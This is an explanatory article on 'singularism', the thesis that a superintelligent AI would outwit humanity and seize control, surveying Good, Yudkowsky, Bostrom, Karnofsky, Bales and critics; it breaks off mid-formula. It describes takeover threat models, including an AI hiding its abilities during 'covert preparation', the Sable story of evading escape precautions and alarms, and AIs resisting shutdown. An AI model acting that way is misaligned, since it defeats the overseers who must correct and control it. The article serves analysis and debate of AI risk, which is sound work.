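# Singularism: the view that a smarter AI would outwit humanity and take control

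## What the view claims and where it came from

Singularism is the view that a sufficiently intelligent artificial intelligence (AI) would outwit humanity and take control of its future. It makes three claims. The first is that intelligence decides who holds power, so an AI much smarter than people would prevail over them even if it began with few other resources. The second is that power would then end up with one agent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. The third is that nobody can foresee what comes after that, which is why the event is called a singularity, like the one inside a black hole.

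The label "singularism" is rare in print. Writers who hold these claims mostly speak of AI takeover, meaning that AI gains control over humanity's future against human wishes. The better-known word, singularitarianism, refers to a movement whose members expect a technological singularity (the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the old models of the future stop working) and work to make it go well. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the writer reports having "singularitarian" on a business card and hopes that many more people will come to share the outlook. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson spelled the word "Singulatarianism" in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where the futures he associates with it include AIs that wipe people out, but also an invitation to upload human brains to a computer cloud and live for billions of years.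 A singularitarian may look forward to the upload without expecting a takeover, whereas a singularist may not want anyone to build the machine.

The word "singularity" is also used more loosely now. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the singularity has already arrived. Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* that two South African experts agree on how to test his statement but disagree on whether it is true. Altman did not mean that an AI had taken control of the world, so a singularity in his sense could be well under way even if all three claims of singularism were false.

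### Claims that come apart

Some people hold only some of these claims. One is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), among the best-known advocates of the idea that a smarter AI would win. In a short essay, he credited the novelist Vernor Vinge with the thesis that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. He listed himself as a supporter of a different thesis, about machines that improve themselves, and warned that the strong forms of the two tend to contradict each other.

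*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues for a 2026 conference, describes a "dominance doctrine" on which the first state or company to build a superhuman AI gains overwhelming superiority over everyone else. Like singularists, adherents of this doctrine expect a single winner and think machine intelligence would decide the contest, but they believe the AI's builder would stay in charge. According to the paper, they do not doubt what an uncontrolled superhuman AI could do, but they expect someone to learn how to control it in time. This expectation is what separates them from singularists.

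Humans could also lose control without any single agent winning it by outwitting them in one decisive contest. The routes that Amadori and colleagues collect include one where organisations hand over decisions bit by bit, because AI systems do the work better and because less hesitant competitors are doing the same.

The claims are separable, so each needs its own evidence. All three together can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance can consistently give all three together anything from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on how the claims are related.

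### What "smarter" means

In this debate, intelligence means skill at reaching goals across many domains. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Intelligence in this sense does not require consciousness, wisdom or good intentions. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in virtually all domains of interest.

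Amadori and colleagues note that some people use "superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds, and others for one that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. The claim that a superintelligence would outwit humanity follows much more easily from the second definition, because an AI could beat every living person at planning and still face armies, companies and scientific institutions that can do things no single person can.

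*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection: Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, as though all agents could be ranked on a single scale, and neither discusses the notion at length in his books. If there is no such scale, "much smarter than us" may have no definite meaning, since a machine could be far ahead of us in mathematics and behind us in politics. The standard definition of superintelligence avoids part of this problem, because an agent that is better in virtually every domain comes out ahead however the domains are weighted. But the argument then applies only to a machine with no weakness that matters in a struggle for power, and a machine could be extremely capable in many fields long before it met that condition.

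### Good's argument of 1965

Alan Turing had the worry early. As Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, recounts, Turing observed in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if they could keep it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. What Turing's remark lacked was a reason to expect the machine to pull far ahead. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied one. The argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave takes up only a few sentences:

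1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

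The third step is nearly true by definition. If people designed the machine and it is better at design than they are, then it can improve on their work, including the machine itself. The fourth step is less certain. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, ever faster, but such a loop can just as well slow down and stop.

Yudkowsky's essay compares a runaway to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* stays below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*), which is two improvements when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows until something outside the loop, such as a physical limit, stops it. Good's "unquestionably" amounts to an assumption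 about *k*. When he set out the argument, the closest he came to defending that assumption was a guess that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. That guess is about how the process starts and gives little reason to think it would continue.

Later writers have tried to fill the gap. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose analysis the online forum LessWrong summarises, based the step from human-level to superhuman AI on an extensible method, one that builders can keep improving once it works. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron might not qualify, since the copy could match a person without showing builders how to make something smarter. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* draws a distinction that Good's five steps do not, between AI that improves only its software, AI that also improves chip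 design, and AI that improves the chip factories too. An explosion that can run on software alone would face the shortest delays, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

Good did anticipate a different obstacle. In a science-fiction story he knew, a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

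The proviso in the last step matters because Good expected the machine to tell its builders how to control it, which helps only if it is already docile when they ask. Six years earlier, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

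None of this made Good want to slow down. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He cited an estimate that Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds. He added that the machine's value might be negative.

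Good also wrote about a single agent at the top. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he pointed out that machines could communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. He thought there should eventually be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, he wrote, they would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to connect themselves. He called this a possible route to world government.

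Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. These errors count against him as a forecaster but don't weaken the argument, since none of its five steps includes a date. An editor of the 1962 book raised a better objection in a bracketed note to Good's chapter, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very high-quality AI would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

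By 1965, Good had written down early forms of nearly all the ideas in singularism, including the claim that the intelligence explosion would transform society in "an unimaginable way". He never combined them into a scenario where AI takes control, and in his version the United Nations runs the oracle.

### Three schools of singularity

By the 2000s, "the singularity" referred to several theses, and Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating them. In a 2007 essay, he sorted them into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

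| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates Yudkowsky lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
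| Event horizon | Human brains produced all progress so far; once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and creates superintelligence before it hits physical limits | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

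Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools, because the event-horizon school holds that nobody can make such a forecast and the explosion school expects progress to become faster than the old curve predicts.

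Singularism draws on two of the schools. The intelligence explosion supplies the very smart AI, and the event horizon supplies the claim that nobody can foresee what follows. Singularism makes little use of accelerating change, because that school's curves put dates on future progress, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the future can't be foreseen. Singularism also makes two assumptions that come from none of the schools. The first is that there would be a single dominant agent, though an explosion could in principle make many AI systems smarter together. The second is that intelligence leads to power. A mind could be far cleverer than any human and still own nothing, command nobody and stay where its builders put it, so a singularist needs a further argument that cleverness would let it change that.

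The combination also inherits some of the tension that Yudkowsky noticed. "An AI would take over" is a forecast about the time after superintelligence, so anyone who thinks that time is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently make it. In practice, people who expect a takeover hold a weaker view of unpredictability. Amadori and colleagues consider it impossible to say precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do, yet they tend to forecast that the result would not be compatible with human life. The third claim therefore has to be limited to how events would unfold and exclude who would win.

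### From von Neumann to Bostrom

Burden et al. trace the term "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, though Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining it in this sense. Good added the idea of a self-improving machine in 1965. In a 1993 essay, Vinge built on Good's work, made the term popular and raised the possibility of human extinction. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued from estimates of the brain's processing power that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

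In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build such an AI. In his writing for the institute, he already claimed that the first self-improving AI to pass the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The institute later turned from building advanced AI to its dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. call that scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time, because the early ideas had no formal framework or observations behind them. They say this changed in the 2000s, when Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others began to treat a future AI as a rational agent that picks whatever action best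 serves its goal, and to work out what such an agent would do. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the results, including the singleton, and brought them to a wide audience.

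## The argument that a smarter AI would outwit humanity

Three works give the fullest case that a much smarter AI could turn its intelligence into control: the paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by Yudkowsky (2008), Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The emphasis differs from one to the next, but the shared argument comes down to five premises:

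1. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence, not strength.
2. Intelligence can produce the other things that bring power, such as money, allies and technology.
3. AI can become far more intelligent than humans.
4. Such an AI would have reasons to seek control.
5. Humans cannot block plans that they cannot foresee.

The conclusion is that if anyone builds such an AI, it will probably take control of humanity's future. This is only probable because a person could accept all five premises and still expect the AI to fail through bad luck, or to get what it wanted without ruling anyone.

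### How intelligence turns into power

In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence gave humans power over stronger animals. Five million years ago, the dominant predators had teeth, claws and powerful muscles, and their prey evolved shells, horns and venom. Our ancestors had little of this, but humans now keep lions in zoos. Bostrom opens his book with the same comparison and applies it to AI. He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that our fate would likewise depend more on a superintelligence than on us once one existed.

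A common objection is that the cleverest people don't run the world. Physicists take orders from politicians, and many rich people are bad at mathematics. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that people hear "intelligence" and think of Einstein, when they should think of humans as opposed to mice or chimpanzees. On that longer scale, Einstein and the village idiot are close together, and a politician's charm comes from a human brain just as a physicist's equations do. He also rejected the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, because intelligence produced guns.

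Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a parable, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of their work. Gods are playing a game on a planet-sized board, each sponsoring a family of species, and the hominid-god says it has nearly won. The redwood-god objects that no animal can think its way into orbit, because it would need a metabolism that purifies rocket fuel. Humans did reach orbit, using fuel they had worked out how to make. The parable illustrates the second premise, that an intelligent agent doesn't have to start with the resources it ends up using.

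The bacteria-god makes a better objection, that brains have not been much of an advantage in billions of years of play. The evidence for the first premise comes from one species on one planet, and that species was not especially powerful for most of its history. A rival explanation is that humans rose more because of accumulated culture than because of individual brains.

Bostrom made the second premise more specific by listing six "cognitive superpowers", which are skills an AI might excel at. Each would give the AI something besides intelligence.

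| Superpower | What an AI could gain from it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A better design for itself, and through that the other five superpowers |
| Strategising | Distant goals, reached in spite of intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human supporters, and permission to do things its overseers had forbidden |
| Hacking | Other people's computers, money and infrastructure |
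| Technology research | New inventions, including weapons and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys influence and services |

Bostrom accepted that a system might have some of these superpowers and lack others. A very large population of human-like minds, for example, could be unbeatable in business but poor at strategy. An AI like that might grow rich and then fail to prevent its own shutdown, so a takeover would probably require several superpowers together. The list also doesn't specify how much time or effort it would take to use each one. Some people resist persuasion, and inventions usually require experiments that more thinking can't speed up.

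### How far above humans AI could go

The third premise requires that human intelligence be far below the limit. It doesn't depend on Good's intelligence explosion, which is one way for machines to get far beyond the human level.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues suggest that humans may be the dumbest species able to build a technological civilisation. Natural selection raises intelligence slowly, but once a species is clever enough to build a civilisation, it does so almost at once by evolutionary standards. The first species to build one should therefore have close to the minimum intelligence needed.

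An AI might also outwit humanity because its hardware could run faster than a brain. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a thousand times a second, and signals travel along them far more slowly than light. In his 2008 paper, Yudkowsky considered a human mind running a million times faster, which he thought physically possible. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Bostrom calls this a speed superintelligence. He also describes a collective superintelligence, made of many lesser minds working together, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better, not just faster.

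The speed version of the argument avoids the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise that objection and note Bostrom's reply that the idea of a being with the same thoughts as a human, only enormously faster, makes sense even if there is no general scale of intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei predicts AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

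### Why an AI would seek control

Yudkowsky gave the name *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* to the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something because it can. An example is arguing that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. Someone who predicts a takeover therefore has to explain why the AI would want to take control.

The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis, defended by Bostrom in a 2012 paper, that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. These include staying in existence, protecting their current goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would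 help it, because it could hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. It would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not prove theorems while switched off.

An AI with such motives could be dangerous without malice. In his best-known line, Yudkowsky wrote that it would neither hate nor love people, but could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

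Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from the same 2012 paper, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so even a very intelligent AI might not aim to leave people alone. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book. They divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. There is only one world to predict, so good predictors come to agree. Any competent system that watches the sky will expect it to be blue, grey or black. Systems that are good at steering can still pursue different outcomes, just as two excellent generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. Training that makes an AI more capable will therefore tend to correct its beliefs without automatically correcting its goals.

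Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence as a theorem, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what their results imply about existential risk. In a toy version, an agent can end up in any of *n* final states, one of which is "switched off", and its favorite state is chosen at random, with each equally likely. The chance that it prefers to be off is 1/*n*. With 100 states, there is a 99% chance that it has a reason to stay on.

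But a real AI's goals are not chosen at random. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2015 that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain the goals of future systems. Instrumental convergence might then be true of most possible goals but, as Bales and colleagues describe the worry, irrelevant to the cases that matter. An AI that wants only to answer the question it is given and then stop has little use for power, and perhaps companies will build only AIs like that.

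Cappelen and colleagues agree that AI systems don't form goals at random, but think that this makes the problem worse. The leading companies want to produce AI workers. A good worker promotes the success of the business, and businesses are already in conflict with one another. Developers would therefore be selecting goals that money and influence help to achieve.

This reply saves the fourth premise but makes it depend instead on what companies choose to build, and they could choose otherwise. The researcher Eric Drexler has long argued that developers can make highly advanced AI without giving it goals in the relevant sense. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he sees support for this in current "agentic" systems, which he describes as ways of organising tasks.

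### How a takeover might go

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the fifth premise in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another supplement to the book. Governments could tighten the rules for laboratories and make the internet much more secure. But they think hardening the world against even the obvious kinds of attack would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and that it almost surely wouldn't work. A superintelligence would find a route that nobody had closed, most likely one that nobody today can anticipate.

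Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because people could block many unforeseen plans at once by denying an AI computing power, money or contact with the outside world. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is also one through which it can do harm. An AI with no such channel would be safe, but nobody would have a reason to pay for it. The premise is much more plausible if it covers only AIs that people are trying to use.

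In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined the premises into a takeover scenario with four phases:

1. Before criticality, human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI, and it depends on them.
2. During self-improvement, the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are. Its abilities grow quickly, and it acquires the superpowers.
3. During covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and intentions, and gathers the resources it needs.
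4. During overt implementation, the AI is strong enough to drop the pretence, and people can no longer stop it.

The AI would outwit people during covert preparation. While it is weaker than the people around it, they could shut it down if they understood what it was doing, so it has to avoid alarming them. This makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret, because a dangerous AI would also behave well at this stage. Bostrom told readers not to focus on the details of his scenario, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could.

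The story in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is similar. A company called Galvanic sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems with an unusual amount of computing power. Galvanic takes half a dozen clever precautions against escape, all of which had worked on earlier models, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a retelling of it. But Sable thinks so much about how to think that its thoughts end up in something like a new language, and an alarm fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but decides not to, because a proof would attract too much attention.

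In the rest of the plot, as Alexander tells it, copies of Sable escape, obtain money and recruit human helpers. Sable can't kill everyone yet because it needs people to keep the power on. Instead it secretly causes a health disaster, and governments and companies give it more and more computers in the hope of a cure. Sable also puts off making itself much smarter because an improved version might not share its goals. (The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued from the same concern that AIs may not seek self-improvement at all, contrary to one part of instrumental convergence.) Once Sable has solved that problem and machines can do all the work, it no longer needs people, and they die.

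Alexander likes the book but not this story. Sable becomes dangerous through a sudden jump in ability, caused by a technique that Yudkowsky and Soares invented for the plot. Alexander says in his Astral Codex Ten review that if they consider such a jump likely, they should have spent more time justifying it, because it separates them from moderates like him. Without the jump, many competing AIs would improve gradually over years, and their makers would have some time to catch the dangerous ones.

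He also complains that the story is too dramatic. He expects people to put AI in charge of much of the economy because it is profitable, without any hacking or disaster. In that case an AI could gain great power without outwitting anyone, and the fifth premise would matter much less.

### Winning by numbers

An AI might not need to be much smarter than people to take control. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. There could be enough almost as soon as the first one is trained, because training an AI takes vastly more computation than running it, and its owner can use the same machines to run copies.

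Karnofsky based his estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Training would then take as much computation as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Machines that could finish the training in a year could afterward run about 300 million copies at a time, and machines that could finish it in three months could run about 1.2 billion.

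Three hundred million workers would be about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky regarded this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

The result is one guess divided by another, so an error in either changes it by the same factor. If running a copy took ten times as much computation, the central estimate in Cotra's report, 300 million years of work would shrink to 30 million. However, Karnofsky had also assumed that training would take fairly little computation, to fit an early arrival date of around 2036, and he thought that using the report's central figures throughout would raise the total. In a newer estimate of the same kind, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies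 of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million at human speed.

AIs need less intelligence to take control if there are many of them. They only have to match skilled people, so the third premise can be far weaker. Humans could understand the AIs' plans and still lose, just as a small country can foresee its defeat by a larger one with equally good generals but be unable to prevent it. Bales and colleagues call this route to power "supernumerosity", as opposed to "supercapability".

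This argument needs an extra premise, that the AIs would cooperate. Three hundred million copies threaten humanity only if they act together, and Karnofsky assumed that they would in order to ask what would happen next. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they have the same goals, or they might keep to the separate tasks that people had given them. Because the copies share a design, a test that exposes one may also expose the rest.

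Karnofsky also considered the objection that people could just turn off the computers. He replied that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to keep a few machines out of reach, perhaps with the help of human allies, and could build up its strength from there. This part of his argument involves some outwitting, though far less than Bostrom's scenario.

### Where the escapes lie

Cappelen and colleagues use a shorter argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their paper then describes four "survival stories" in which humanity is not destroyed. These stories reject different premises of the five-premise argument.

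| Survival story | What happens | Where the argument fails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough | Premise 3 | Progress has been fast, and large numbers of human-level AIs might be enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | At none of the five, because nobody builds the AI | Every developer gains by continuing while others stop |
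| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | Premise 4 | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Premise 5 | Safety has to be nearly perfect for a very long time |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to halt further progress in AI. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident might persuade governments to agree to such a ban. They therefore conclude that safety research, by preventing smaller accidents, may also make a ban less likely.

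Oversight is difficult largely because small risks add up over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues are considering. If a dangerous AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of slipping past its overseers and destroying humanity, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a simpler list of ways to survive: a technical obstacle, easy alignment and a moratorium. He does not include oversight.

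To estimate the risk of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90 per cent chance. They made up these inputs to show how the calculation works, so the results aren't evidence of how large the risk is. But the calculation does show how confident an optimist must be. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent to keep the risk down to 5 per cent.

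Humanity could survive, in this sense, even if AI took over. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI has political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. In one version of their alignment story, AIs take over the world government and people flourish under it. Singularists would then have been right that humanity would lose control.

None of the four stories rejects the first two premises. But humanity might also survive because an extremely intelligent AI had excellent plans and no means of carrying them out. Critics who doubt that intelligence brings power would point to this possibility.

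### From power to power over people

Even an AI that did become powerful might not take power away from anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. He points out that assuming humans must lose power if AI gains it confuses the two. One person can gain power-to at nobody's expense. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer can do more than before, and so can the patients. People subjected to illegitimate power-over, however, do lose something. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to. It gives an AI reasons to want money, energy and computers, but it doesn't directly give it a reason to rule over people.

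Bales sees two ways to fill the gap in the argument. An AI might seek power over people as a means to something else, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. It might also take the resources people depend on, without seeking to command anyone.

If an AI wants labour or safety from interference, it has both the ability and a reason to control people only when its abilities fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak AI can't control people, and a vastly superior one has little reason to, because it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. Beyond a certain point, then, this motive for domination weakens as the AI gets smarter, which is a problem for singularism. Even inside the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often trade for what they want because war is expensive and they might lose, and an AI that attacked people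 would also face any other AIs on their side.

An AI that simply takes resources doesn't have to be in the Goldilocks zone. It could make human life impossible by using up what people need, even if people had nothing to offer it and posed no danger to it. This risk depends on how much the AI wants. Bales compares two AIs. One aims to give advice, within the next minute, on a single share purchase. The other aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first needs few resources, but the second could always use more, and if AIs of that kind were strong enough to take nearly everything, they might do so.

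An AI takeover could be more or less bad for people. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI has illegitimate power over humans, incapacitation, in which humans can no longer build good lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. For example, disenfranchised humans might keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These people would be free and comfortable, but nearly everything that happened would be beyond their influence. Singularists predict at least disenfranchisement, and many of them expect something much worse.

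Bales closes with ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity, including that some AIs will have large, long-term goals, that people will voluntarily hand them a lot of power, and that force will work better for them than cooperation. The case for disempowerment doesn't require all ten. Bales grants that it is fairly strong if AIs will be radically more capable than humans and pursue power without limit, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagine. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

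## The argument that one agent would end up in control

An AI takeover could leave many AIs in power, because the reasons an AI might have for seeking money and computers apply equally to a hundred rival AIs that keep one another in check. Singularists expect a single winner, and their usual argument has three steps. First, a project that is slightly ahead starts improving very fast and ends up far ahead. It can then overpower everyone else. Finally, it uses that ability to make its position permanent.

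### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

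The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also includes a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, if it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. Once enough people follow such a code and can check who else does, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. Bostrom (1998) had already told a mailing list that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind", since a singleton could contain many independent minds. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

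Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. He thought this more likely true than not. His historical evidence is the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend could stop at a few large blocs, and Bostrom noted that cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder. Even if the trend does lead to a singleton, it is a trend towards larger human institutions. It gives little reason to expect an AI to be in control, so singularists need a separate argument for that claim.

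A singleton need not be bad. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent a race to colonise space that, in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, wastes resources everyone could have shared. It could also stop one group from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else, so a singleton formed early and by agreement might protect against the takeover that singularists fear. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

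A singleton is dangerous because all of civilisation would depend on one agency. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton.

A bad singleton might also last forever. States usually fall to foreign rivals or to their own people, and a singleton has no foreign rivals strong enough to threaten it. Bostrom suggested that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might remove the threat from its own people too, but this depends on technologies that nobody had when he wrote.

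### How fast the leader would pull away

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Someone with this ability might use it to create the kind of world order he calls a singleton.

Very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that copies of one AI could together do more valuable work than all of humanity while serving many different owners. The AI would be in use everywhere, but no single agent would control what the copies did. She considered this the usual outcome for a new technology.

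Bostrom therefore looked for something that could put one project far ahead of the rest. The main candidate was the speed of the "takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, the group's notes on the previous chapter, lists his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In past technology races between great powers, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. With such a lead, the first project to begin a fast takeoff would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably advance together, and a moderate takeoff could have either outcome.

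Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff is:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

He calls the effort "optimisation power" and the resistance "recalcitrance". The crossover is his term for the point at which the AI begins to supply more of the effort than everyone else combined. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If resistance stays constant and the AI puts all its ability into improving itself, its capability grows exponentially.

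If resistance falls, growth is faster still. Bostrom illustrated this with an AI whose capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover, and whose resistance to improvement halves with each doubling. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover.

He had some reasons to think resistance might be low around the human level. The project could buy more computers, and an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb a large library within weeks. But researchers often make the easiest improvements first, which raises the resistance to later ones.

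The formula doesn't show which of these effects is stronger. The only way to measure resistance is to divide the effort by the improvement it produced, so the formula fits any history of progress, fast or slow. Using it to forecast progress requires a further claim about how resistance will change, which amounts to a claim about the returns to research. Bostrom himself called the formula merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

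### What a small lead is worth

Suppose two projects improve along the same path, one of them three months behind the other. Under exponential growth, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is always

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

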